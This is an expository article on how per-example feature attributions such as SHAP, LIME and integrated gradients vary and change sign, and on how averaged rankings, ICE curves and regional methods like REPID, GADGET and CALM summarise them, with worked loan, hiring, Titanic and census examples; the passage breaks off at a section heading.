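# Unstable per-example feature attributions and the averages built from them

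## What an attribution score measures and why people average it

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs, or features. Each feature gets a score, which is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Researchers developed these scores because neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees perform too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the model's parameters. Each score describes only one example, but analysts average scores over datasets to say which features matter to a model in general. The scores being averaged can vary greatly from one example to the next.

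Attribution scores are commonly used in lending. In the United States, a lender that declines an application has to give clear reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) try to meet this duty with attribution scores in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Suppose a lender has a very simple risk model that starts at 20 points, adds half a point for every percent of income that goes to debt payments, adds 4 points for every recent credit inquiry (a check by any lender on the applicant's file) and subtracts 1 point for every year of credit history. The lender declines anyone above 45 points. Here are two invented applicants next to the average one.

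| | Average applicant | Applicant A | A's scores | Applicant B | B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, % of income | 30 | 42 | +6 | 36 | +3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2 | 5 | +12 | 1 | −4 |
| Years of credit history | 10 | 4 | +6 | 16 | −6 |
| Risk points | 33 | 57 | +24 | 26 | −7 |

The lender turns A down, and recent inquiries account for 12 of the 24 points between A and the average. For B, whom the lender accepts, the same feature has a score of −4. This is a sign flip, meaning that one feature has a positive score in one explanation and a negative score in another. The model is the same for both applicants and adds 4 points per inquiry, but A has three more inquiries than average and B has one fewer.

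Each column of scores in the table is a per-example attribution, which divides one prediction among the input features by giving each feature a score. Many papers call this a local explanation.

### How explainers compute the scores

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. Each employee gets the average amount their arrival adds to the profit, taken over all the groups of colleagues who might already be there. In SHAP the features are the employees and the prediction is the profit, so a SHAP value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all subsets of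 the other features. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, called the base value. In one credit case in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the SHAP values account for the drop from an average of 0.7 for "good credit" to the applicant's 0.32, and the application fails.

For a linear model there is a shortcut, and the loan table uses it: multiply each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average. (Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the base value in this case. That would be 20 for the loan model, where the average prediction is 33. The two agree when every feature averages zero.)

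*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME treats the model as a black box and studies its behaviour only near one example. For a document, it makes many copies with words deleted at random and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model with only a few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In one illustration, a prediction of flu gets positive weights for sneezing and headache and a negative one for the absence of fatigue. LIME scores need not add up to the prediction, though Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of regression gives Shapley values with a particular choice of weights for the copies.

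Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs the model's gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes. The gradient at the example itself can be a poor guide. If the output has levelled off there, the gradient is zero, even for a feature that took the output all the way from 0 to 1. The method therefore starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

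$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

### One prediction worked by hand

The Shapley formula behind SHAP is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over the subsets without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output with only the features in $S$ available. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the features could join.

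$v(S)$ is difficult to compute because a model with two inputs cannot run with one of them missing. SHAP fills in the missing input with values from other examples, called the background data, and averages the outputs. These examples determine the reference point for every score.

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses a model small enough to work through in full. A moving company's model takes two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant is male and whether they lift well, and outputs 1 (hire) only if both are true. Half of all applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and the remaining 10% are women, none of whom lift well. The example applicant is a man who lifts well, so the model outputs 1.

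With neither feature available, $v$ is the average output, 0.5. With only his sex, and lifting filled in from the whole population, $v$ is still 0.5, because half of all applicants lift well. With only his lifting, and sex filled in from the whole population, $v$ is 0.9, because 90% of applicants are men. With both, $v$ is 1. His sex therefore adds 0 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.05. Lifting adds 0.4 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.5, the difference between the model's prediction for him and the average output.

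This calculation draws absent features from their marginal distribution, that is, from how common their values are overall, whatever else is true of the applicant. The name for this choice is the interventional value function:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for randomly drawn values of the features outside $S$. The observational value function draws absent features from the conditional distribution instead, meaning only from examples that match the features already available:

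$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Two of the four numbers change. His sex alone now gives 0.556, because five men in nine lift well, and his lifting alone now gives 1, because every good lifter is a man. The SHAP values become 0.028 for sex and 0.472 for lifting.

That is a small shift, but Merrick and Taly also consider a model that hires every man and ignores lifting. For the same applicant, marginal filling gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. Conditional filling gives 0.05 to each, because anybody who lifts well must be a man. Someone checking the model for bias would conclude from the conditional scores that sex and lifting count equally, even though the model uses only sex.

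Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and offered marginal filling as a convenient approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal filling is in fact the right method. The inputs of a program cause its output, so the way to find the effect of one input is to set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, as marginal filling does. This reasoning does not depend on what causes what outside the computer. The objection is that setting inputs by hand creates cases that do not exist. The calculation above needed the model's output for a woman who lifts well, and there are none, so the score depends partly on how the model behaves where it has no data. Conditional filling avoids such cases, but its averages are hard to estimate because few examples may share the value being held fixed.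 The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall, whose exact height hardly anybody else in a dataset will match.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know about the model the bank uses, so a feature that model ignores should score zero. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares much less about the particular model and may want related genes to share the credit. This seems right, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the matter as a source of controversy. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) write in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that the interventional version is more common in practice because conditional distributions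 are hard to sample from.

### From single scores to a ranking

An attribution for one applicant does not carry over to the next. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which describes a conversational guide to credit-score explanations, includes a warning that the chart for one applicant does not show how important factors are across applicants. Yet people often need to know which features matter overall. A hospital would want to know if its diagnostic model relied on patient ID numbers, and Ribeiro and colleagues mention a real case in which those numbers gave away the answer. Scientists train models on their measurements to learn which variables to study, and they drop those that appear not to matter. Nobody can do this by reading ten thousand separate explanations, so people look for global importance, one number per feature meant to describe its role across a whole dataset.

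The usual recipe is short. An analyst runs SHAP on every example and puts the results in a matrix, with a row for each example and a column for each feature, as the lecture slides of SLDS LMU's *Global SHAP* lay it out. The analyst then drops the minus signs, averages each column and sorts the features by the result. This average is the mean absolute attribution:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

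Applied to the model that hires only men who lift well, with marginal filling, the recipe gives these figures.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Score for sex | Score for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who lifts well | 50% | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| Man who does not | 40% | 0 | −0.50 |
| Woman who does not | 10% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average with signs | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute attribution | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

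Lifting ranks first by a wide margin. The average uses absolute values because SHAP values are measured from an average, so positive and negative ones tend to cancel, and here they cancel completely. Dropping the signs hides the direction of the effect. In the slides, temperature and year rank at the top for a model of bike rentals, but the ranking doesn't show whether warm weather raises or lowers rentals. Mean absolute attribution also measures how far a feature moves the predictions, not how much it improves them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a separate measure, SAGE, that divides the model's reduction in error among the features. Very different sets of scores can have the same average, so a ranking can mislead even when every score is correct.

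### What "instability" can mean

People call attributions unstable when a feature's scores vary. Scores vary for four separate reasons, and addressing one does not address the others.

Heterogeneity means real differences between examples in how a fixed model uses a feature. In the hiring model, being male raises the output from 0 to 1 for someone who lifts well and does nothing for someone who does not. This is called an interaction, because the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The loan model is a milder case. An inquiry lowers every applicant's score by the same 4 points, and only the applicants' own values differ, but that was enough to change the sign of an attribution. More computing power will not remove these differences, because they are facts about the model and the people it assesses. One number per feature may therefore not be enough to describe the model,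 and separate groups may need separate numbers.

Estimation noise comes from random sampling. Exact SHAP values require an output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so general-purpose explainers use a random sample. Two runs on the same model and prediction can therefore give different scores. LIME's damaged copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that sampling as a distinct source of uncertainty. Some explainers built for one type of model, including versions of SHAP for linear models and decision trees, aren't random in this way once the analyst has fixed the background data. For the rest, the question is whether the sample was large enough for the score to settle, and Merrick and Taly suggest reporting a confidence interval with the score.

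Scores can also differ without any randomness when people choose different explainers or background data. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at inputs 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

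The background matters just as much. Suppose the lender compares applicant B only with people it accepted, who average half an inquiry each. B's score for inquiries then moves from −4 to +2, although the applicant, model and explainer are the same. Nair and colleagues list several reference points a lender might use for a refused applicant, from near-perfect values on every feature to the closest point at which the application would succeed. For an applicant who asks how to get credit, *Do not explain without context* (2021) recommends a comparison with people who repaid their loans. None of these comparisons is wrong, so the choice should depend on what the person reading the scores needs.

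A lender that retrains its model, on newer data or from a different random starting point, may get one that predicts equally well but relies on different features. Correlated features make this likely. If income and rent rise and fall together, a model can put its weight on either. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that even ordinary linear regression can reach the same accuracy with different coefficients. Each set of scores may describe its own model correctly, but it remains unclear whether a high score reveals something about borrowers or only about one of many models that predict equally well.

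## A small model in which one feature's score changes sign

The sign flip in the loan model came only from the applicants' own values. A score can also flip because the model uses a feature in opposite directions for different examples. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated a relationship of this kind with only three inputs:

$$y = 0.2x_1 - 5x_2 + 10x_2\,\mathbb{1}[x_3 \ge 0]$$

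The last factor is 1 when $x_3$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent of each other, and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. (The simulation also adds random noise to $y$, which makes no difference to the calculations below.)

The two $x_2$ terms add up to $5x_2$ when $x_3$ is at least 0, and only $-5x_2$ remains when $x_3$ is below 0. The model is therefore $0.2x_1 + 5sx_2$, where $s$ is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

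The SHAP value of $x_2$ depends on what $x_2$ adds before and after $x_3$ is available. The term $0.2x_1$ involves neither feature, so it drops out of every difference, leaving four averages to compute.

| Features available | Average output | At $x_2 = 0.8$, $x_3 \ge 0$ | At $x_2 = 0.8$, $x_3 < 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0, because $s$ is +1 and −1 equally often | 0 | 0 |
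| Only $x_3$ | 0, because $x_2$ averages 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | $5sx_2$ | +4 | −4 |

So $x_2$ adds nothing if it joins first and $5sx_2$ if it joins second. Its SHAP value is the average of the two:

$$\phi_2 = 2.5\,s\,x_2$$

The score for $x_2$ is $2.5sx_2$, which at $x_2 = 0.8$ is +2.0 or −2.0, depending only on $x_3$. The feature $x_3$ gets the same score, because neither feature changes the average output without the other. Suppose two examples have $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, but $x_3$ is 0.3 in the first and −0.3 in the second. The model outputs 4.1 for the first, with scores of +0.1, +2.0 and +2.0 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. It outputs −3.9 for the second, with scores of +0.1, −2.0 and −2.0.

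The usual global ranking uses the mean absolute attribution, which is 1.25 for both $x_2$ and $x_3$ and 0.1 for $x_1$. This correctly ranks the two features that matter equally at the top, but it doesn't show that raising $x_2$ raises half the predictions and lowers the other half.

### A flat average made of crossing curves

Analysts more often look for the direction of an effect with a partial dependence curve. To draw it, an analyst sets $x_2$ to one value in every example, leaves the other features as they are, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values. In this model, half of the examples contribute $5x_2$ to the average and the other half contribute $-5x_2$, so the average is 0 at every value of $x_2$ and the curve is flat.

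Goldstein and colleagues got nearly the same result from a trained model. They drew 1,000 examples from the formula and fitted gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Plotted against $x_2$, the raw data form a clear cross, but the model's partial dependence curve is nearly flat. A reader who saw only this curve would conclude that $x_2$ has no real effect, a conclusion Goldstein and colleagues call "plainly wrong".

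Their remedy is to plot a separate curve for each example, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. For the formula above, every ICE curve of $x_2$ is a straight line with a slope of +5 or −5. All the lines pass within 0.2 of zero at $x_2 = 0$, so the rising and falling ones cross in the middle of the plot. The trained model's curves look much the same.

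Real ICE plots are harder to read because the curves start at different heights and overlap. Goldstein and colleagues therefore offer two variants. A centred plot subtracts from each curve its value at a chosen point, often the feature's lowest value. In the small model, all the lines would start at 0 at $x_2 = -1$ and end at +10 or −10 at $x_2 = 1$. A derivative plot shows the slope of each curve. Without interactions, all the slopes fall on a single line. In the small model, they would form two flat lines, at +5 and −5.

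Goldstein and colleagues tried ICE plots on a dataset of Boston house prices, using a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the median price in each census tract. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes is nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. The centred ICE curves spread apart by up to about 14% of the full range of prices. Their slopes are close to zero for every tract up to an age value of about 60, beyond which some are positive and others negative. When the curves were coloured by number of rooms, greater age went with higher predicted prices in tracts with larger homes and lower predicted prices in tracts with smaller ones. The researchers had to choose the number of rooms themselves, because an ICE plot shows that curves disagree but not which other feature is responsible. With fifty features, they might have to try many colourings to find it.

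### Sign flips without an interaction

A change of sign is weak evidence of an interaction, because ordinary linear models produce it all the time. In a linear model, feature $j$ contributes $a_jx_j$ when its value is available and $a_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$ on average when it is not. The difference is the same whichever other features have already joined, which gives the shortcut behind the loan table:

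$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proves a longer formula for models made of several linear pieces, which reduces to this one when there is only one piece. Every feature with a nonzero coefficient has positive scores on one side of its mean and negative scores on the other. In the small model, the coefficient of $x_1$ is always 0.2, but its score is +0.1 at $x_1 = 0.5$ and −0.1 at $x_1 = -0.5$.

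Yes/no features go further and produce two separate clusters. Suppose a feature adds $b$ to the output when it is present, and a share $p$ of examples have it. Its mean is $p$, so the scores are

$$\phi = b(1-p)\ \text{ if present}, \qquad \phi = -bp\ \text{ if absent.}$$

If a lender adds 10 points for a past default and one applicant in ten has defaulted, the feature's score is +9 for everyone who has defaulted and −1 for everyone else. A histogram of these scores has two spikes with nothing between them. The model applies the same rule to all applicants, but a reader could easily take the spikes as proof that it treats two kinds of people differently. The gap between the spikes is always $b$, but their positions depend on how common the feature is, and so does the average size of the scores, $2|b|p(1-p)$.

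A curved effect can also change a score's sign. Goldstein and colleagues also simulate $y = x_1^2 + x_2$ with inputs between −1 and 1. The average of $x_1^2$ is 1/3, so the score of $x_1$ is $x_1^2 - 1/3$, which is negative near the middle of the range and positive at both ends. The model again has no interaction, so the ICE curves of $x_1$ are parallel parabolas.

LIME's scores are slopes. Amoukou and Brunel cite a proof that for a linear model these scores are proportional to the model's own slopes, so unlike SHAP scores, they don't change sign when a feature's value crosses its mean. On such a model, LIME and SHAP can therefore give the same feature opposite signs for the same example, even when both are calculated correctly.

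### How to tell a reversal from a distance

In a simpler model, $0.2x_1 + 2.5x_2$, the effect of $x_2$ is always the same. The scores of $x_2$ are $2.5x_2$ in this model and $2.5sx_2$ in the original. Since $x_2$ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, both sets of scores are spread evenly from −2.5 to +2.5. They therefore have the same histogram, mean, standard deviation and mean absolute value, and no statistic computed from the scores of $x_2$ alone can show whether its effect changes sign.

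The same thing happens with clusters. Suppose two models use a yes/no feature that half of the examples have. For examples with the feature, the first model always adds 4 points. The other model adds 8 points if a separate yes/no condition holds and subtracts 8 if it doesn't. The condition holds for half of the examples, independently of the feature. The feature's SHAP values are as follows.

| | Model that always adds 4 | Model that reverses, condition holds | Model that reverses, condition fails |
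|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Feature absent | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Both histograms have two equal spikes, at +2 and −2, but in the first model every example at +2 has the feature, while in the second model half of them do.

It is enough, then, to plot each score against the feature's own value, with one dot per example. This is known in software packages as a SHAP dependence plot. For the plain model, the dots lie on a single rising line. For the model of Goldstein and colleagues, they form a cross, with dots at both +2.0 and −2.0 when $x_2 = 0.8$. For the parabola, they form a single U-shaped curve.

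The plot works because of a decomposition that Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, take from earlier work. For independent features a SHAP value equals the feature's main effect, which depends only on its own value, plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. If there are no interactions, all examples with the same value of the feature have the same score. Vertical spread at a given value must then come from an interaction or from estimation noise. (If features are correlated and the explainer uses conditional filling, spread can also appear without an interaction, since part of one feature's credit then depends on the values of its relatives.)

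The decomposition also explains why SHAP understates reversals compared with ICE curves. In the small model, the ICE slopes are +5 and −5, but the dots in the dependence plot have slopes of +2.5 and −2.5 because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to $x_3$. The more features an interaction involves, the smaller each feature's share.

### Why the signed scores average to zero

The scores of the yes/no feature average $p \cdot b(1-p) - (1-p)\cdot bp$, which is zero. The scores of $x_2$ also average zero, with or without the reversal. In any model, each feature's scores average zero if the examples being explained are also the background data.

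The proof is short when the features are independent. Take any set $S$ of available features. Because of independence, the mixtures of an example's own values and background values behind $v(S)$ have the same distribution as real examples. Averaged over all examples, $v(S)$ is therefore the model's overall average output $\bar f$, whichever features are in $S$. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of differences between two such quantities, so

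$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_i] = \sum_S w_S\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v(S\cup\{i\})] - \mathbb{E}[v(S)]\bigr) = \sum_S w_S\,(\bar f - \bar f) = 0$$

where $w_S$ is the fraction in the Shapley formula.

The average is still zero with correlated features and marginal filling, but this proof does not apply because the mixtures can include people who do not exist. A SHAP value with marginal filling averages comparisons with single background examples. Comparing Ann with Ben divides the difference between their predictions among the features, and comparing Ben with Ann gives the same division with the signs reversed. When everybody explained is also in the background, each comparison occurs in both directions and the total cancels. This is why the signed averages in the hiring model were exactly zero even though sex and lifting are correlated there. Exact conditional filling also gives zero, because averaging a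 conditional average over everything it conditions on returns the overall mean.

The rule fails when the explained examples and the background differ. If the lender explains all its applicants against the accepted ones only, the mean score for inquiries is +6, because the average applicant has 1.5 more inquiries than the average accepted applicant. Using a random subset of background rows to save time will usually leave the means slightly off zero, as will rough estimates of conditional averages. The rule does not apply to integrated gradients with a fixed baseline. On a linear model, that method's average score for a feature is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's mean and its baseline value.

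A mean signed SHAP value near zero is therefore not a reason to drop a feature. When the mean is far from zero, it mostly reflects how the explained group differs from the background data.

### Splitting the data where the curves disagree

A single curve can misdescribe the model when two groups of examples behave differently, so the next step is to find the groups. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) does this with a decision tree that sorts examples by the shape of their ICE curves. The analyst chooses one feature of interest, here $x_2$, and the method works as follows.

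It first computes every example's ICE curve at a fixed grid of values and subtracts from each curve its own mean. Differences in height disappear, and only differences in shape remain. It then measures how much the curves in a group $\mathcal{N}$ disagree:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{N}) = \sum_{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \bigl(\text{curve}_i(x^{(k)}) - \text{average curve}(x^{(k)})\bigr)^2$$

This quantity sums the squared distances between each curve and the group's average curve over all grid values $x^{(k)}$. Herbinger and her co-authors prove that it depends only on interactions with the feature of interest. If the feature has no interactions, the centred curves coincide and the sum is zero.

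The method then tries every possible threshold on each of the other features. For each one, it divides the examples into those at or below the threshold and those above it, and adds the disagreement in the two groups. It keeps the split with the smallest total.

When this search is applied to the small model with a grid of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, each centred curve has the values $5sx_2$ and the average curve is flat at zero. Each curve's squared distances from the average sum to 25 × (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = 62.5.

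| Split | Disagreement per example |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5 |
| $x_1$ at 0 | 62.5 |
| $x_3$ at 0.5 | 41.7 |
| $x_3$ at 0 | 0 |

Splitting on $x_1$ doesn't help because each half still has as many rising curves as falling ones. Splitting on $x_3$ at 0.5 gives one group with only rising curves and one mixed group. Splitting on $x_3$ at 0 separates the rising curves from the falling ones completely, so the search selects that split. The split identifies both the feature responsible for the reversal and the value at which it happens.

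The method repeats the search within each half. It stops when it reaches a maximum depth, when a group would have too few examples, or when a split removes less than a chosen fraction of the disagreement that the previous split removed. In a harder simulation, where the slope of $x_2$ depends strongly on $x_3$ and weakly on $x_1$, the first split was on $x_3$ and removed 83.5% of the disagreement. Splitting both halves on $x_1$ removed another 14%.

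Herbinger and her co-authors also applied REPID to a random forest trained on 891 Titanic passengers to predict who survived, and examined how age affects the prediction. The partial dependence curve falls until about age 20 and then levels off. The effect of age depends mostly on sex. Splitting the passengers by sex removed 28% of the disagreement, and splits by passenger class, fare and port of embarkation removed another 17%, 13% and 6%. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival drops steeply from birth until somewhere between 20 and 30. For women in the upper and middle classes or with expensive tickets, it is high at every age and rises slightly until 30. For women with cheap tickets in the lowest class, it falls with age. The overall curve is closest to the men's and has the wrong shape for many of the women. The splits left 36% of the disagreement unexplained,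 so some passengers do not fit their group's curve well either.

REPID grows a new tree for each feature of interest, so an analyst with ten features may have to keep track of ten different sets of regions. In 2023, Herbinger and colleagues addressed this with GADGET, which adds up the disagreement over several features and looks for one set of regions that reduces the total. GADGET also works with SHAP values instead of ICE curves. The analyst should then recompute the SHAP values inside each region, because each region has its own background. Within the examples where $x_3$ is at least 0, the small model is $0.2x_1 + 5x_2$, so the score at $x_2 = 0.8$ rises from +2.0 to +4.0.

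Their main example uses data on COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. They trained their own model to predict its high and low ratings for 3,373 defendants from age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. GADGET split the defendants first on age, at about 32, and then on prior crimes, and the resulting four regions removed 86% of the disagreement. Predicted risk falls quickly with age for defendants with few prior crimes and slowly for those with more than four. Across all defendants, the model assigns slightly higher risk to African-American than to Caucasian defendants. That difference is small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for younger ones with many, but much larger in the other two regions. An auditor who saw only the overall average would underestimate the difference in those two regions. These results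 describe their own model, and they do not claim that COMPAS itself works this way.

### When the regions are wrong

Decision trees are sensitive to small changes in the data, and a different first split changes everything below it. The REPID paper acknowledges the problem, though its repeated simulations gave stable rankings of interactions. A retrained model may also have learned different interactions, in which case the regions should change.

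Correlation between features is a more serious problem. ICE curves, like marginal filling, use combinations of feature values that never occur. Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a relationship like the small model's, with a slope of +3 or −3 depending on the sign of $x_3$, and made the two interacting features increasingly correlated. Up to a correlation of 0.7, all versions chose the right feature for the first split in all 30 runs. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, the version based on ICE curves chose correctly in only 70% of runs and the SHAP version in 97%. A version based on accumulated local effects, which measures small changes in the output around real examples, chose correctly in every run. The errors come from the network's behavior where it had no training data. They don't contradict the REPID paper's theorem that correlation between the feature of interest and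 the others does not influence the splits, because the theorem takes the trained model as given.

GADGET can also find too many regions or too few. In a simulation with five true regions, it found between 3 and 16, with a median of 9, when used with accumulated local effects and a random forest. With SHAP values that stayed fixed after the first split, the median was 2, because interactions among three or four features make up so little of each score. Limiting the depth keeps the result readable but leaves real differences within regions.

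Screening the features first helps. The 2023 paper does this by shuffling the outcomes, which destroys any real interaction, then retraining the model many times and recording how much the curves disagree by chance. The test keeps a feature only if its disagreement in the real data exceeds 95% of those chance values. On a spam filter with 57 features, this test and a simpler one left 12, and GADGET then found five regions that removed 67% of the disagreement. Someone still has to read twelve plots with five curves each, which is a lot of work when a third of the disagreement remains.

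### Regional scores and regional models

Amoukou and Brunel make the more basic objection that a SHAP value mixes regions even when it is calculated exactly. Their example is a model that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is at most 0 and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise, with all inputs again spread evenly between −1 and 1. For an example with negative $x_6$, the model ignores $x_3$, but the SHAP value of $x_3$ is $x_3/4$ because some of the averages don't fix $x_6$ and so include positive values, for which the model uses $x_3$. The score of $x_1$, which the model does use for this example, is only $3x_1/4$.

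They regard this as an error, but it seems fairer to say that SHAP measures something else. It compares an example with the whole population, and $x_3$ matters for half of that population. The scores will still mislead anyone who reads them as a list of the features the model used for this example.

Their alternative, R-LOCO, trains a second model for each feature, leaving that feature out, and records how much worse the prediction gets for every example. It then groups examples with similar patterns of losses and gives each example its group's average losses as its scores. In 50 simulated runs with the model above, 97% of R-LOCO's top-ranked features were ones the model used in that region, against 41% for SHAP and 53% for LIME. The margin shrank to 67% against 44% on a model with products of features. Part of the advantage comes from the test, which counts any credit to a feature from another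 region as a mistake.

R-LOCO also fails on the pattern this section began with. Amoukou and Brunel discuss the model $x_2 \cdot \text{sgn}(x_1)$, in which the sign of $x_1$ determines the direction of $x_2$'s effect. Removing either feature gives a loss of $x_2^2$ in both regions, so the losses can't separate the groups. Amoukou and Brunel propose adding the signed change in the prediction and expect clustering to succeed after that, but it would still fail here. When $x_1$ is negative and $x_2 = 0.8$, the signed change is −0.8 and the loss is 0.64. Both numbers are the same when $x_1$ is positive and $x_2 = -0.8$. As with the histograms, the method needs the value of $x_2$ as well as the scores.

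Another option is to build the regions into the model instead of finding them afterwards. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes such a model, called CALM. It starts from the generalized additive model, which predicts by adding one curve per feature and therefore cannot represent interactions. CALM allows each feature several curves and chooses among them using simple conditions on other features. To find the conditions, it trains an ordinary black-box model and uses GADGET's measure of disagreement to build a separate tree for each feature, as in REPID. It then fits the curves to the data.

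In a CALM for bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. The reversal is real, and readers can see both it and its cause in the plot. An additive model with a single curve for the hour would average the two.

CALM was more accurate than a standard additive model on 11 of 24 datasets and level with it on the other 13. Against a model that adds two-feature surfaces, it was more accurate on one, level on 12 and less accurate on 11, so the simpler plots come with some loss of accuracy. In a study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with the surfaces. They all saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gap.

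CALM's splits are moderately stable. When the researchers refitted it on five overlapping portions of each dataset, all five versions chose exactly the same set of splitting features for 71% of the features. That figure counts "no split" as agreement, and CALM only considers splitting a feature if its disagreement is at or above the median, so many of the matches are features that were never candidates. Agreement is probably lower among the features that do get several curves. The thresholds were more stable, and when the same rule appeared in at least three of the five versions, its threshold typically varied by less than a tenth of the feature's standard deviation.

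## A census and a health dataset ranked by different summaries

Splitting data into regions takes time, and developers often begin with a plain ranking of features. For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers in the summer of 2020 about how they use interpretability tools. The developers worked in medicine, finance, retail and other fields. All ten ranked features by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, though the interviews weren't designed around that practice. They used the ranking to check that a model relied on sensible features, to choose features for closer study and to describe the model to colleagues. Some already knew that an average can undervalue a rare feature that matters a lot when present.

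### Four rankings of the same scores

Okeson and colleagues trained two models and ranked each model's features in four ways to find out what the average leaves out. One model uses the Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US Census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Its features include age, education, occupation, marital status, race and sex. The other uses NHANES, a health study that followed people over time, to predict a person's risk of death. Its features include age, body mass index, blood pressure and blood tests, and it outputs the logarithm of the person's risk relative to the typical risk.

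They computed SHAP values for the training examples and summarised each feature's scores as follows.

| Summary | Calculation | What a high rank means |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | Average size of the scores, ignoring sign | The feature moves predictions a lot on average |
| Range | Largest score minus smallest | The feature matters greatly for at least a few examples |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | The feature matters for a sizeable share of examples |
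| Frequency in the top three | Share of examples in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores | The feature is often one of the main influences on a prediction |

Age ranks first for both models by mean absolute attribution, but other features change rank when the summary changes. In the Adult model, capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute attribution and second by range, because a few people in the data have unusually large losses. The ranking can't show whether those losses are real or data errors, but it gives a developer a reason to check.

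Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute attribution and is well above hours worked per week (0.73 versus 0.43), but it is among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count has a large typical range. A few outliers probably account for the red cell count's large range.

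The count of top-three appearances also has a weakness. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, point out that a feature gets a score near zero when its value is close to the reference point, even if its coefficient is large. They conclude that rankings within single examples cannot show which of two features is more important. Someone who works average hours will have a small score for hours even if the model relies heavily on that feature, so the 34% depends partly on how many people work unusual hours.

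### Three features with the same average

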